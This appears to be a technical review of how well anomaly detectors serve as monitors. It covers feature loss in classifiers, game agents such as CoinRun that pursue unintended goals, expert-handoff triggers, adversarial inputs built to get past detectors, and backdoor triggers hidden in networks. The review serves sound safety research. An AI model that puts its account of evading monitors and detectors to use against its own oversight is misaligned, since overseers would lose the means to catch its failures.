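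The plot doesn't prove that the layer had lost the difference, since it leaves out all the other directions. A network with only three classes also needs to learn unusually little about animals. Other new classes are easier to detect. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) retrained a document classifier 20 times, five times without each of four classes. The Mahalanobis distance detected the missing class with an average AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the class.

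### Splitting the error in two

To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate the penultimate activations of normal images from those of OOD images, and scored it on unseen images. The builder of a real monitor can't do this because they have no examples of the coming shift. Li and colleagues ran the oracle on four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of OOD images, including ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000.

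A linear detector scores an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers. The oracle is such a sum, fitted using the correct answers, so a linear detector without them shouldn't outperform it. This bound is approximate because the oracle is trained on a limited sample and doesn't optimize the AUROC directly. Even the oracle made mistakes on the harder sets, and Li and colleagues attribute these to *indistinguishable features*.

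They attribute a second part of the error to *irrelevant features*, meaning directions that add noise to the distance without helping to expose the shift. To measure it, they found the directions in which normal and OOD activations together vary most, and computed the Mahalanobis distance in only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best. If $A_M$ is the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, $A_S$ the AUROC with selected directions and $A_O$ that of the oracle, the error splits into

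$$1-A_M=\underbrace{(1-A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_S-A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant}}+\underbrace{(A_O-A_S)}_{\text{other}} .$$

If $A_M$, $A_S$ and $A_O$ were 0.75, 0.87 and 0.93, for example, the 25 points of error would consist of 7 from indistinguishable features, 12 from irrelevant features and 6 from other causes. The average gain of more than 10 points from selecting directions, mentioned earlier, corresponds to the error from irrelevant features. For the two vision transformers, selecting directions closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

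The selection doesn't carry over to other shifts, because each shift moves the activations along its own directions. Methods that guess the relevant directions from normal data alone don't solve this. On the vision transformers, relative Mahalanobis detected ImageNet-OOD little or no better than the plain distance did. Describing normal data more accurately doesn't necessarily help either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved even though the new matrix described normal activations less accurately.

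Balachandran gives a short proof that a detector fitted on normal data can't find the right direction by itself. Suppose the new inputs have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ as the normal ones, but their mean differs by $\Delta$. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance then depends only on the size of the shift, $\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, and not on its direction. In the earlier example of a shift of five standard deviations in one of 512 directions, a linear classifier given the direction has an AUROC above 0.999, while the Mahalanobis distance reaches about 0.7.

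Real networks can also encode a shift that distance-based detectors largely miss. Balachandran fine-tuned a language model to sort newsgroup posts by topic, leaving out posts about Macintosh hardware. A linear classifier trained on labeled activations separated these posts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.91, but the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances reached only 0.57.

### Nonlinear scores and earlier layers

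A nonlinear method can make fewer errors than the linear oracle on the same features, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible for every method that uses those features. Suppose one number in a layer is close to 0 for normal inputs, and close to either −5 or 5 for new ones, equally often. A weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5, but the Mahalanobis distance separates the two groups almost perfectly because it squares the deviation. The oracle's performance is therefore not a strict upper bound for the Mahalanobis distance or more flexible detectors. Its error suggests that the difference between normal and new inputs is hard to find in the features, but doesn't prove that the difference is absent.

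A chest X-ray experiment by Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, supports this reading. They trained a classifier to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung and then gave it X-rays of fractures. The Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.580, while a score called ODIN reached 0.841. In a second test with other diseases, the AUROC was 0.526 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.862 for ODIN. ODIN changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence, then uses the confidence on the changed image as the score. Calculating that direction involves every layer, so ODIN can pick up differences in how the network processes an image that a distance at one layer misses.

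The oracle also read only the penultimate layer. Since an earlier layer contains at least as much information, the difference between cats and dogs must be present somewhere before the point where the network discards it. Whether a simple detector can find it there is an empirical question. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computed one simple score, the energy, at every layer:

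$$E_\ell(x)=-\log\sum_i e^{a_\ell^i(x)},$$

where $a_\ell^i$ is the $i$-th number in layer $\ell$'s activation. They compared the output layer with the hidden layer that turned out best for each set of OOD images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC changed as follows.

| Change in the images | Output layer | Best hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New classes, similar-looking photographs | 0.876 | 0.903 |
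| New classes, different-looking images | 0.912 | 0.960 |
| Familiar classes with noise, blur and other corruptions (average of 19) | 0.781 | 0.939 |

Hidden layers helped far more with corrupted images than with similar-looking new classes. Across 12 combinations of network and training data, the best hidden layer beat the output layer in only 6 for similar-looking new classes, compared with 10 for different-looking ones. These results are biased in favor of the hidden layers, because Guglielmo and Masana used the correct answers to choose both the layer and whether high or low energy should count as unfamiliar. Combining all the layers without this knowledge usually worked worse than using the output layer alone. But energy adds up a layer's numbers without comparing them to normal values, so a distance fitted to each layer might detect more.

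### Larger networks and training on outliers

Li and colleagues argue that training a network on more varied data helps with missing features but doesn't fully solve the problem. They compared 12 networks of increasing size, up to a version of DINOv2 pretrained on 142 million images. Even with that version, the linear oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best practical score fell well short of the oracle.

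In a comparison of 54 networks, some pretrained ones did much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images. But those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, so they had already learned to separate many of the supposedly new classes. Such pretraining is useful in practice if the new inputs a network will meet resemble something in its pretraining data. The result is only weak evidence about how well these networks would detect inputs unlike anything in that data.

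More recent networks show the same pattern on a harder test. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tried 21 detectors on each of eight image classifiers. The best combination, which used the 6.7-billion-parameter network DINOv3, still missed 64.4% of the images from new classes at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images.

They also tested networks that match images with text, such as SigLIP 2. One can score an image by how much of its similarity goes to the names of known classes rather than to the names of other things. The choice of those other names made an enormous difference:

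| Information given to SigLIP 2 | New-class images missed |
| --- | --- |
| Names of the known classes only (best score) | 71.8% |
| Also about 19,600 names of similar things, written by a language model | 51.3% |
| Also the correct names of the new classes | 6.0% |

SigLIP 2's features contain nearly all of the necessary information, but the detector lacks information about which features are relevant. In Li and colleagues' terms, the problem is irrelevant features, not indistinguishable ones. This supports the view that broad pretraining provides better features, but it also shows that better features alone don't produce a good detector. A game-playing agent or a narrow medical classifier trained from scratch on one task may well have both problems.

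Another proposed fix, *outlier exposure*, trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a separate set of outlier images. Li and colleagues found that it improved a CIFAR-10-trained ResNet-18's detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outlier images. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions by more than 10 points.

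Adding an explicit "none of these" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network identified bottles and cans as "none of these", but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Changes of appearance and changes of meaning

Most of the evidence suggests that detectors are better at spotting changes of style than new classes, although one might expect the opposite if late layers mainly keep what separates the known classes. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on narrow collections, such as satellite photographs, tissue slides and playing cards, with a third of the classes held out. They then tested detectors on the held-out classes and on completely different kinds of image, such as handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage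 of these test images that detectors missed when 95% of normal images pass, averaged over ten collections, for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 unless marked otherwise.

| Score | Held-out classes | Different kinds of image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier's confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbors | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbors on DINOv2, without fine-tuning | 79.7 | 0.9 |
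| Both nearest-neighbor scores, one after the other | 64.3 | 2.5 |

All the scores missed most of the held-out classes. The pretrained network almost never mistook a digit for a tissue slide, but it was the worst at detecting a new kind of tissue. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports a similar split for a pretrained network used alone, which missed 1.09% of images from other domains and 81.21% of new classes within the domain. The Mahalanobis result also shows that the information loss in Yang and colleagues' theorem was far from complete in practice, since a total loss should have made the different kinds of image much harder to detect.

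This comparison doesn't fully separate appearance from meaning, because a handwritten digit differs from a tissue slide in both. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, separates them better by comparing new classes with ImageNet-R, a set of familiar classes in unfamiliar renditions. Recent detectors flagged the familiar classes more readily than the new ones, even when the two sets were about equally similar to the training images. In one example, three detectors rated a familiar image as more normal than 99% of the new-class images. After a modest change in the image's appearance, the three figures fell to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4%, although the correct label and the classifier's answer did not change. A monitor that uses such a detector raises false alarms on harmless changes and misses many of the inputs that the network is bound to get wrong.

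The opposite test changes the class but not the source of the images. For this, Rozumnyi and colleagues used mislabeled photographs from ImageNet's own validation set. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labeled "electric ray". They kept 655 that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Because these were collected in the same way as the normal images, a detector can't rely on differences in source or style. On EVA-02, a strong classifier, the best of the 21 detectors missed 65.0% of them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, an earlier benchmark with images from elsewhere.

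Style can't account for all of that difference, because the set also selects for new classes that are hard to recognize. A photograph entered the set only if a person had once mistaken it for a known class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a more controlled design, ImageNet-FS-X, which applies the same changes of appearance to known and new classes. Researchers can then measure separately whether a detector flags new classes and whether it still accepts known classes when their appearance changes.

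A builder can run a small version of this test by holding out a known class, but the class has to be absent from both the network's training data and the detector's trusted data. Balachandran found that when both included memos, the Mahalanobis distance detected memos with an AUROC of only 0.555, because memos were part of the data that defined normal. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.937. Removing the class only from the trusted data is quicker but makes the test too easy, because the network has already learned to separate that class. In 20 such tests on image classifiers, the better of two distance scores had an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00.

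## Game-playing agents that pursue the wrong goal

For an agent, the central question is whether alarms go off when it pursues an unintended goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests several kinds of alarm on the obvious case, the CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin.

### Handing control to an expert

Trinh and colleagues trained two CoinRun agents with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first agent trained on ordinary levels, and the second, the expert, trained on levels with the coin in a random place. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. At every step, a trigger compared a score with a threshold, and if the score crossed it, the expert chose the action for that step only.

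The researchers left the cost of the expert's time out of the reward because it depends on the application. Instead, they varied the threshold and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the expert acted. One trigger is better than another if it leads to a higher average reward at the same share. This measures whether alarms are useful rather than whether they are correct, since a correct alarm doesn't increase the reward if one expert action at that point can't change the outcome.

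Five of the triggers measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. They used the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action drawn, the raw output score behind each, and the entropy of the whole distribution. The other two used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal inputs close to a fixed point. One took the game's image as input and the other took the agent's penultimate activations, and both were trained on ordinary levels as examples of normal input.

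| Trigger | When it called the expert | Reward compared with calling at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action uncertainty (five measures) | Mostly at the far wall | Clearly lower |
| Deep SVDD on the picture | Not reported | About equal at best |
| Deep SVDD on penultimate activations | Throughout the level, with no relation to the coin | About equal |

The agent earned more with any of the seven triggers than it did without help, and the five uncertainty measures performed about equally well. But the uncertainty alarms mostly came after the agent had passed the coin and reached the far wall, and rarely when it encountered the coin.

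One would expect this from an agent that has learned to go right. A coin in the middle of the level doesn't make that goal any harder to pursue, so it shouldn't make the agent less certain of its actions. The agent faces a situation its training didn't cover only when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end as it always did in training. Action uncertainty reflects how hard the learned goal is to pursue, and is a poor indicator of whether that goal is the right one.

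The thresholds provide further evidence. Trinh and colleagues set them at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels, and a threshold that flagged 20% of steps there also flagged about 20% of steps on levels with moved coins. The same was true at other percentiles. So, averaged over whole episodes, the agent was hardly more uncertain when the coin had moved. (Some of this is unavoidable, since most frames of a level with a moved coin look ordinary.)

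### Why random calls do so well

The random baseline calls the expert with a fixed probability at each step. It did much better than the uncertainty triggers and about as well as Deep SVDD on activations. Trinh and colleagues suspect it did well because random calls also come early and in the middle of a level, when the expert can still steer toward the coin.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. If the coin is within reach for 20 steps and the expert acts on a random 10% of steps, the chance that it acts at least once in that window is

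$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

An uncertainty trigger with the same 10% budget spends most of it at the wall.

An agent that calls for help at random does better than one that gets no help, so outperforming the unaided agent is not evidence that a monitor detects anything. The monitor also has to outperform random calls made at the same rate, and the activation detector did not.

### Two policies trained on the test levels

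To see how much room for improvement there was, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, these policies chose whether to take the first agent's action or the expert's. One policy received the picture, and the other received the first agent's penultimate-layer activations. Neither is a practical monitor, because both have to be trained on the shifted levels before the shift occurs.

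Both earned far more than random calls, and more even than the expert playing alone. But they called the expert at different times:

| Input to the policy | Calls when the coin is visible | Calls when it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Penultimate activations | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The policy that was given the picture had learned to hand control to the expert when it saw a coin, while the policy that was given the activations tended to hand over control near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins were on ledges, so calling the expert there was a good strategy even for a policy that couldn't detect coins.

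Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations don't represent the coin, and that any monitor built on them without labels is therefore fundamentally limited. But the policy that read the activations still beat random calls by a wide margin, so the penultimate layer does contain information about when help is worthwhile. Deep SVDD read the same layer and made no apparent use of it. Missing information can't be the whole explanation for the detector's failure. As with the image classifiers, part of the problem is that a detector fitted on normal data doesn't know which differences matter. (Some of the policy's advantage may have nothing to do with detecting failures, though. Since both reference policies beat the expert, being able to choose between two players seems to help by itself.)

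The call rates are also harder to interpret than Trinh and colleagues suggest. They write that the second policy's calls don't depend on the coin's location, yet it called more than twice as often when no coin was visible. The activations must therefore vary with the coin's presence, although the terrain or the agent's progress through the level could account for the difference. The ledge explanation doesn't obviously fit either. If coins are often on ledges and the policy calls near ledges, it should call more often when a coin is in view. Perhaps it called as it approached the ledge, before the coin appeared.

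### Does the network represent the coin?

A policy trained for reward uses whatever information is easiest to turn into reward. The first agent, for example, learned to run right even though its input images contained the coin. The second reference policy's failure to use the coin therefore suggests that information about the coin is hard to extract from the penultimate layer, but doesn't show that it is missing.

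A probe trained on frames labeled by whether a coin is visible would be a more direct test. The frames would have to come from levels where the coin has been moved, because on ordinary levels a probe could succeed by detecting the wall beside the coin. Trinh and colleagues did not train such a probe or test any layer before the penultimate one.

A negative result from a linear probe wouldn't be conclusive either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether probes could decode a map of a grid world from a language model's activations. Linear probes reached only 39.1% accuracy and did worse than the study's main probes, which recovered the rough position of the goal. The activations seem to encode this information nonlinearly.

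*Understanding RL Vision* found a direction in the middle layer of another CoinRun network that responds strongly to coins and influences the network's estimate of its chance of success. In one episode, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The researchers concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin.

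However, the coin direction also responds to a small square in the corner of the picture that turns white when the agent runs right at full speed, so it isn't a clean coin detector. Every training level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so their effects are difficult to separate. For example, if the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points at the end of a level, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

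Editing the network can show whether it uses a feature. When the researchers removed the direction that responds to saws, the share of levels lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. The share was 32.20% when the saws were invisible, so the network also had other ways to detect them. The researchers ran the same test for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

The agent controlled by this network also runs past moved coins, so a middle layer can respond to coins even when the agent doesn't pursue them. Both findings may be correct if the coin is represented in the middle of the network and mostly lost by the penultimate layer. That would also explain why Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to their agent's estimate of future reward. But the networks and versions of the game differ, so this remains a guess. The evidence doesn't support the stronger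 claim by Trinh and colleagues that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, since they examined only one hidden layer.

A monitor on the middle layer would have a timing problem. The agent is always in the center of the picture, and in training the coin is always ahead of it, so coins never appear in the left half. If the agent runs past a moved coin, the coin enters the left half, and a detector that tracks positions should flag this as very unusual. By then the agent has already made its mistake. Before that, the coin is in the right half, where coins are normal, and only the missing end wall beside it is unusual. An early alarm therefore requires a score that responds to unusual combinations of features, such as a Mahalanobis distance fitted to activations that retain spatial positions. Trinh and colleagues didn't test such a score.

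### A maze agent that tracks its intended goal

The best evidence that an agent can represent the intended goal and still pursue another comes from a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

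A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels track the position of the cheese. To check that the agent uses them, they replaced the numbers in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to a chosen part of the maze.

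So an agent with a partly wrong goal can have a usable representation of the right one. The maze agent had more use for such a representation during training than the CoinRun agent did, because the cheese's position varied within its corner. The result also supports the earlier argument against pooling when an object's position matters.

The maze agent also shows that unfamiliar inputs need not lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A perfect detector of moved cheese would therefore raise most of its alarms on episodes that end well. Three distances (from the cheese to the corner, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line and in steps) predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting success.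 The straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, as if seeing the cheese nearby made the agent more likely to go for it. A monitor that used these distances would probably raise fewer false alarms, but building it would require examples of the agent both succeeding and failing on moved cheese.

### Harder levels instead of moved goals

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, extended the approach to more games. It introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deciding when an agent should yield control to an expert and when to take it back. The benchmark covers 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 video games including CoinRun, and 5 simulated robot tasks. The researchers compared 23 methods. Each expert call deducts a share $\alpha$ of the average reward per step, and the final score is an average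 over different values of $\alpha$.

The benchmark's version of CoinRun doesn't move the coin but trains the agent on easy levels and tests it on hard ones, so the agent's failures are mostly failures of capability. Deep SVDD on activations had done better than measures based on the agent's output when the coin was moved, but in the benchmark the output-based measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. The different kind of failure may explain this change in the ranking of triggers, since an agent may well be uncertain about a jump it can't manage but is confident when it runs past a coin.

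Calling for help at random did well again, beating more complex methods in several environments. No method was the best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Among reference policies trained on the test levels, those that received the picture beat those that received only activations or action probabilities in 15 environments. The gap was smaller in the grid worlds, where the input is simple enough that the agent's activations contain most of the relevant information. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop easily extractable information about when it needs help.

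The benchmark also includes a way to choose thresholds without access to the test levels. It simulates the test on training levels, using a half-trained copy of the agent in place of the agent and the fully trained agent in place of the expert. The threshold that works best in this simulation is then used in the real test. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments, although in CoinRun, tuning on the real test conditions would have worked noticeably better. The simulation is also less suitable for agents that pursue the wrong goal, because they are skilled and a half-trained agent is not.

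Neither study provides much evidence about anomaly detectors in general, because the only one either tested was Deep SVDD, which Danesh and colleagues ran with a software library's default settings. The Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbors might do better.

### Predicting the goal from the training

One can try to predict which goal an agent will pursue from its training, rather than wait for an alarm. Brown and Young's maze agents had consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, and the researchers tried to predict those preferences. They used a larger set of 298 agents, trained on either one goal or two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

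Their method gives every object a value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The list $\phi$ marks the object's color and shape, $w$ holds ten numbers that describe what the agent has learned to value, and $S$ is a table that describes how strongly training on one feature affects the others. Given objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that the agent reaches $a$ first is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

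where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training on a goal with features $\phi_g$ changes $w$ from its previous value $w_0$ to approximately

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^\top\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^\top\phi_g .$$

This is the smallest change to $w$ that raises the goal's value to $1/\tau$, a constant that reflects how reliably agents reach their goals. A second stage of training starts from the $w$ produced by the first, so earlier goals still affect $w$. All the agents share the same 57 fitted numbers: $\tau$, a starting value for $w$ and the entries of $S$.

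For example, an agent trained only to reach a red cross might be placed in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring. The fitted values are 0.57 for the blue cross and −1.34 for the red ring, so shape counts for more than color. With these values, the agent should reach the cross first in about 58% of episodes, the ring first in 9%, and neither in 33%.

In 87.7% of cases, the method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often. The figure was 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither. Both figures exclude near-ties and come from the data used for fitting. The predictions were almost as good for agents left out of the fit. The average divergence between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.153 for those agents and 0.151 for the full data, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. When fitted only on agents with one training stage, the method predicted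 the preferences of agents with two stages much better than guessing (0.185 compared with 0.378).

An agent's history matters for these predictions. A version that used only the last training goal had an error of 0.204. The order of the goals helped little, since a version that did not use it had an error of 0.153 on the full data.

The fitted numbers may not apply elsewhere. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color counted for more than shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young found. Both groups used convolutional networks and PPO. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, on a single type of maze. Their method describes goals only as objects with colors and shapes, so it can't represent "go right" and couldn't have predicted the CoinRun result.

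Unlike a runtime monitor, a prediction based on an agent's training is available before deployment, when the builder can still change the training. It can show that an agent trained on red crosses will probably pursue blue ones, but it can't flag the maze in which this happens unless something else recognizes the objects.

Training on levels that expose a wrong goal can help prevent an agent from learning it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyzes a method based on regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and what the agent earns. If only one training level in 10,000 has a moved coin, an agent that always runs right loses almost no reward on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Minimizing the worst-case regret instead focuses training on those rare levels. The paper proves that approximately achieving this objective prevents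 the wrong goal, while approximately maximizing average reward may not if such levels are rare enough. In experiments, current regret-based training methods reduced goal misgeneralization but didn't always prevent it. They also can't help with a shift that the level generator never produces.

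## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An adversary tries to get past the monitor, unlike the researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun. Anomaly detection usually relies on undetected errors being rare, but an adversary can cause them as often as they like.

### Why rarity stops helping

Suppose a network gives a wrong answer with a normal anomaly score on one in ten million natural inputs. At a million inputs a day, that is one undetected failure every ten days on average. But an attacker who finds one of these inputs can send it a thousand times a day, however rare it is under the training distribution.

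Recall becomes misleading too, because it is an average over a set of bad inputs. If a monitor catches 99% of them, someone who tries 100 unrelated ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse any that worked. A conformal threshold doesn't help, since it limits only false alarms.

Reading more layers doesn't solve the problem by itself. Each number in the first layer of an image classifier is a weighted sum of pixel values. If the attacker changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$, that number changes by at most

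$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big|\le \epsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

With $\epsilon=8/255$ and weights whose absolute values add up to 5, an adversary can change the weighted sum by at most about 0.16. If the sum normally has a standard deviation of 1, this change is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Later layers can amplify it, however. If it grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer, it reaches about 9 after ten layers. By then, a picture of a cat can have the activations of an ordinary picture of a truck, so a detector that measures the distance to the nearest class doesn't flag it.

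Detection can still work. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies small changes in directions where normal activations hardly vary, and a joint fit over layers might flag the odd combination of cat-like early activations and truck-like late ones. Detectors catch many attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but an attacker who knows the monitor can also optimize the input for a low score.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

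Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector able to withstand such an attacker would also solve the problem of classifying altered images correctly, which researchers have found very hard.

Let $g$ be a classifier with a detector attached, so that it either returns a label or rejects the input. Let $x$ be an unaltered input with correct label $y$. Then $g$ is robust on $x$ at distance $e$ if

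- $g$ accepts $x$ itself and labels it $y$, and
- for every input within distance $e$ of $x$, $g$ either returns $y$ or rejects.

Without the first condition, a detector that rejects everything would count as robust.

From $g$, one can build a classifier $h$ that never rejects. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, return $g$'s label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ for any $x'$ that $g$ accepts, and return the label $g(x')$.
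3. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose $g$ is robust on $x$ at distance $e$, and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $e/2$ to get $\hat x$. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, the label it assigns is correct by the second condition. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must succeed, because $x$ lies within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts $x$.

The search may find some other point $x'$ instead of $x$, but its label is still right. By the triangle inequality,

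$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac e2+\frac e2=e .$$

So $x'$ is within $e$ of $x$, where $g$ can only return $y$ or reject. Since $g$ accepted $x'$, it returned $y$. The classifier $h$ never uses the random label in step 3 for an input on which $g$ is robust. Therefore $h$ is robust at distance $e/2$ on at least as many inputs as $g$ is at distance $e$.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

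### What the theorem rules out

The classifier $h$ is far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values. If $e/2$ allows each value to change by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are about $9^{3072}$ pictures to search, and no known faster method is guaranteed to find an accepted picture.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that a fast detector must lead to a fast classifier. It rules out a robust detector only for problems that have no robust classifier, however slow. That alone is a weak conclusion, since human vision suggests that robust classifiers exist. Tramèr considers it more important that $h$ needs no training data beyond what $g$ used. Robust classification currently seems to be limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, training on altered images can bring accuracy on altered training images to 100%, while accuracy on altered new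 images stays much lower. A detector that implies a far better classifier from the same data would be surprising, even if the classifier is slow.

The theorem applies to any layer, score or combination of layers, because it treats the detector as a black box. But it requires the attacker's changes to be limited by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Jailbreaks usually have no such limit, since the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

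Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at $e/2$ into a slow detector robust at $e$ by rejecting any input within $e/2$ of a point the classifier labels differently. Results for systems with proven robustness suggest that the factor of two is about right. One classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255, and a detector built by other researchers has 37% at 8/255.

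Any limit proved for all classifiers at a given distance also applies to detectors at twice that distance. (The paper says half the distance, which seems to be a slip.) For example, on some tasks, a classifier with high accuracy on ordinary inputs cannot also have high accuracy on altered ones.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 detectors. Most of the original papers gave separate error rates, so he bounded the total error by their sum. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had a 5% error rate on ordinary images, had a 20% false positive rate and missed 19% of attacks, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier can match that accuracy at half the distance, where the best known classifier reached only 10%.

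For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was far better than the best one known. One claim for handwritten digits couldn't have been right, because it allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace the picture. The claims were too high mainly because most researchers had tested only fixed attacks that didn't take the detector into account. Detectors have often failed against attackers who knew about them.

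Classifiers have improved since 2022. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a best confirmed accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 when each color value may change by up to 8/255 of its range. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviews 186 robust classifiers from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024, and gives the top scores for other settings. The table compares these scores with those of four of the implied classifiers. "Euclidean" means the ordinary distance between pictures, with color values scaled from 0 to 1.

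| Images | Implied by the detector | Best classifier in 2022 | Later record, at a smaller distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (the detector of Lee and colleagues) | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | 74.97% at 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 (another detector) | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | 74.97% at 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 90% at 0.85 | 66% | 87.28% at 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% at 4/255 |

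All four would still be records, even though the later classifiers have the advantage of an easier attack in this comparison. The last two records may also be slightly too high, because the same method scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the standard test, but RobustBench lists 73.10% after a stronger attack. A few of the other claims now look less remarkable. For example, one detector's claim implied 68% on ImageNet at 1/255, and the classifier that reached 62.12% at 4/255 could plausibly match that.

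Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%.

### Triggers hidden in the network

An attacker may also tamper with the network so that it misbehaves on a secret input called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a monitor can recognize the trigger when it arrives. They describe the problem as a game:

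1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks an altered function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

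The trigger comes from the same distribution as every other input, so an anomaly detector cannot detect it from the raw input. A detector can only identify it from how the function processes the input.

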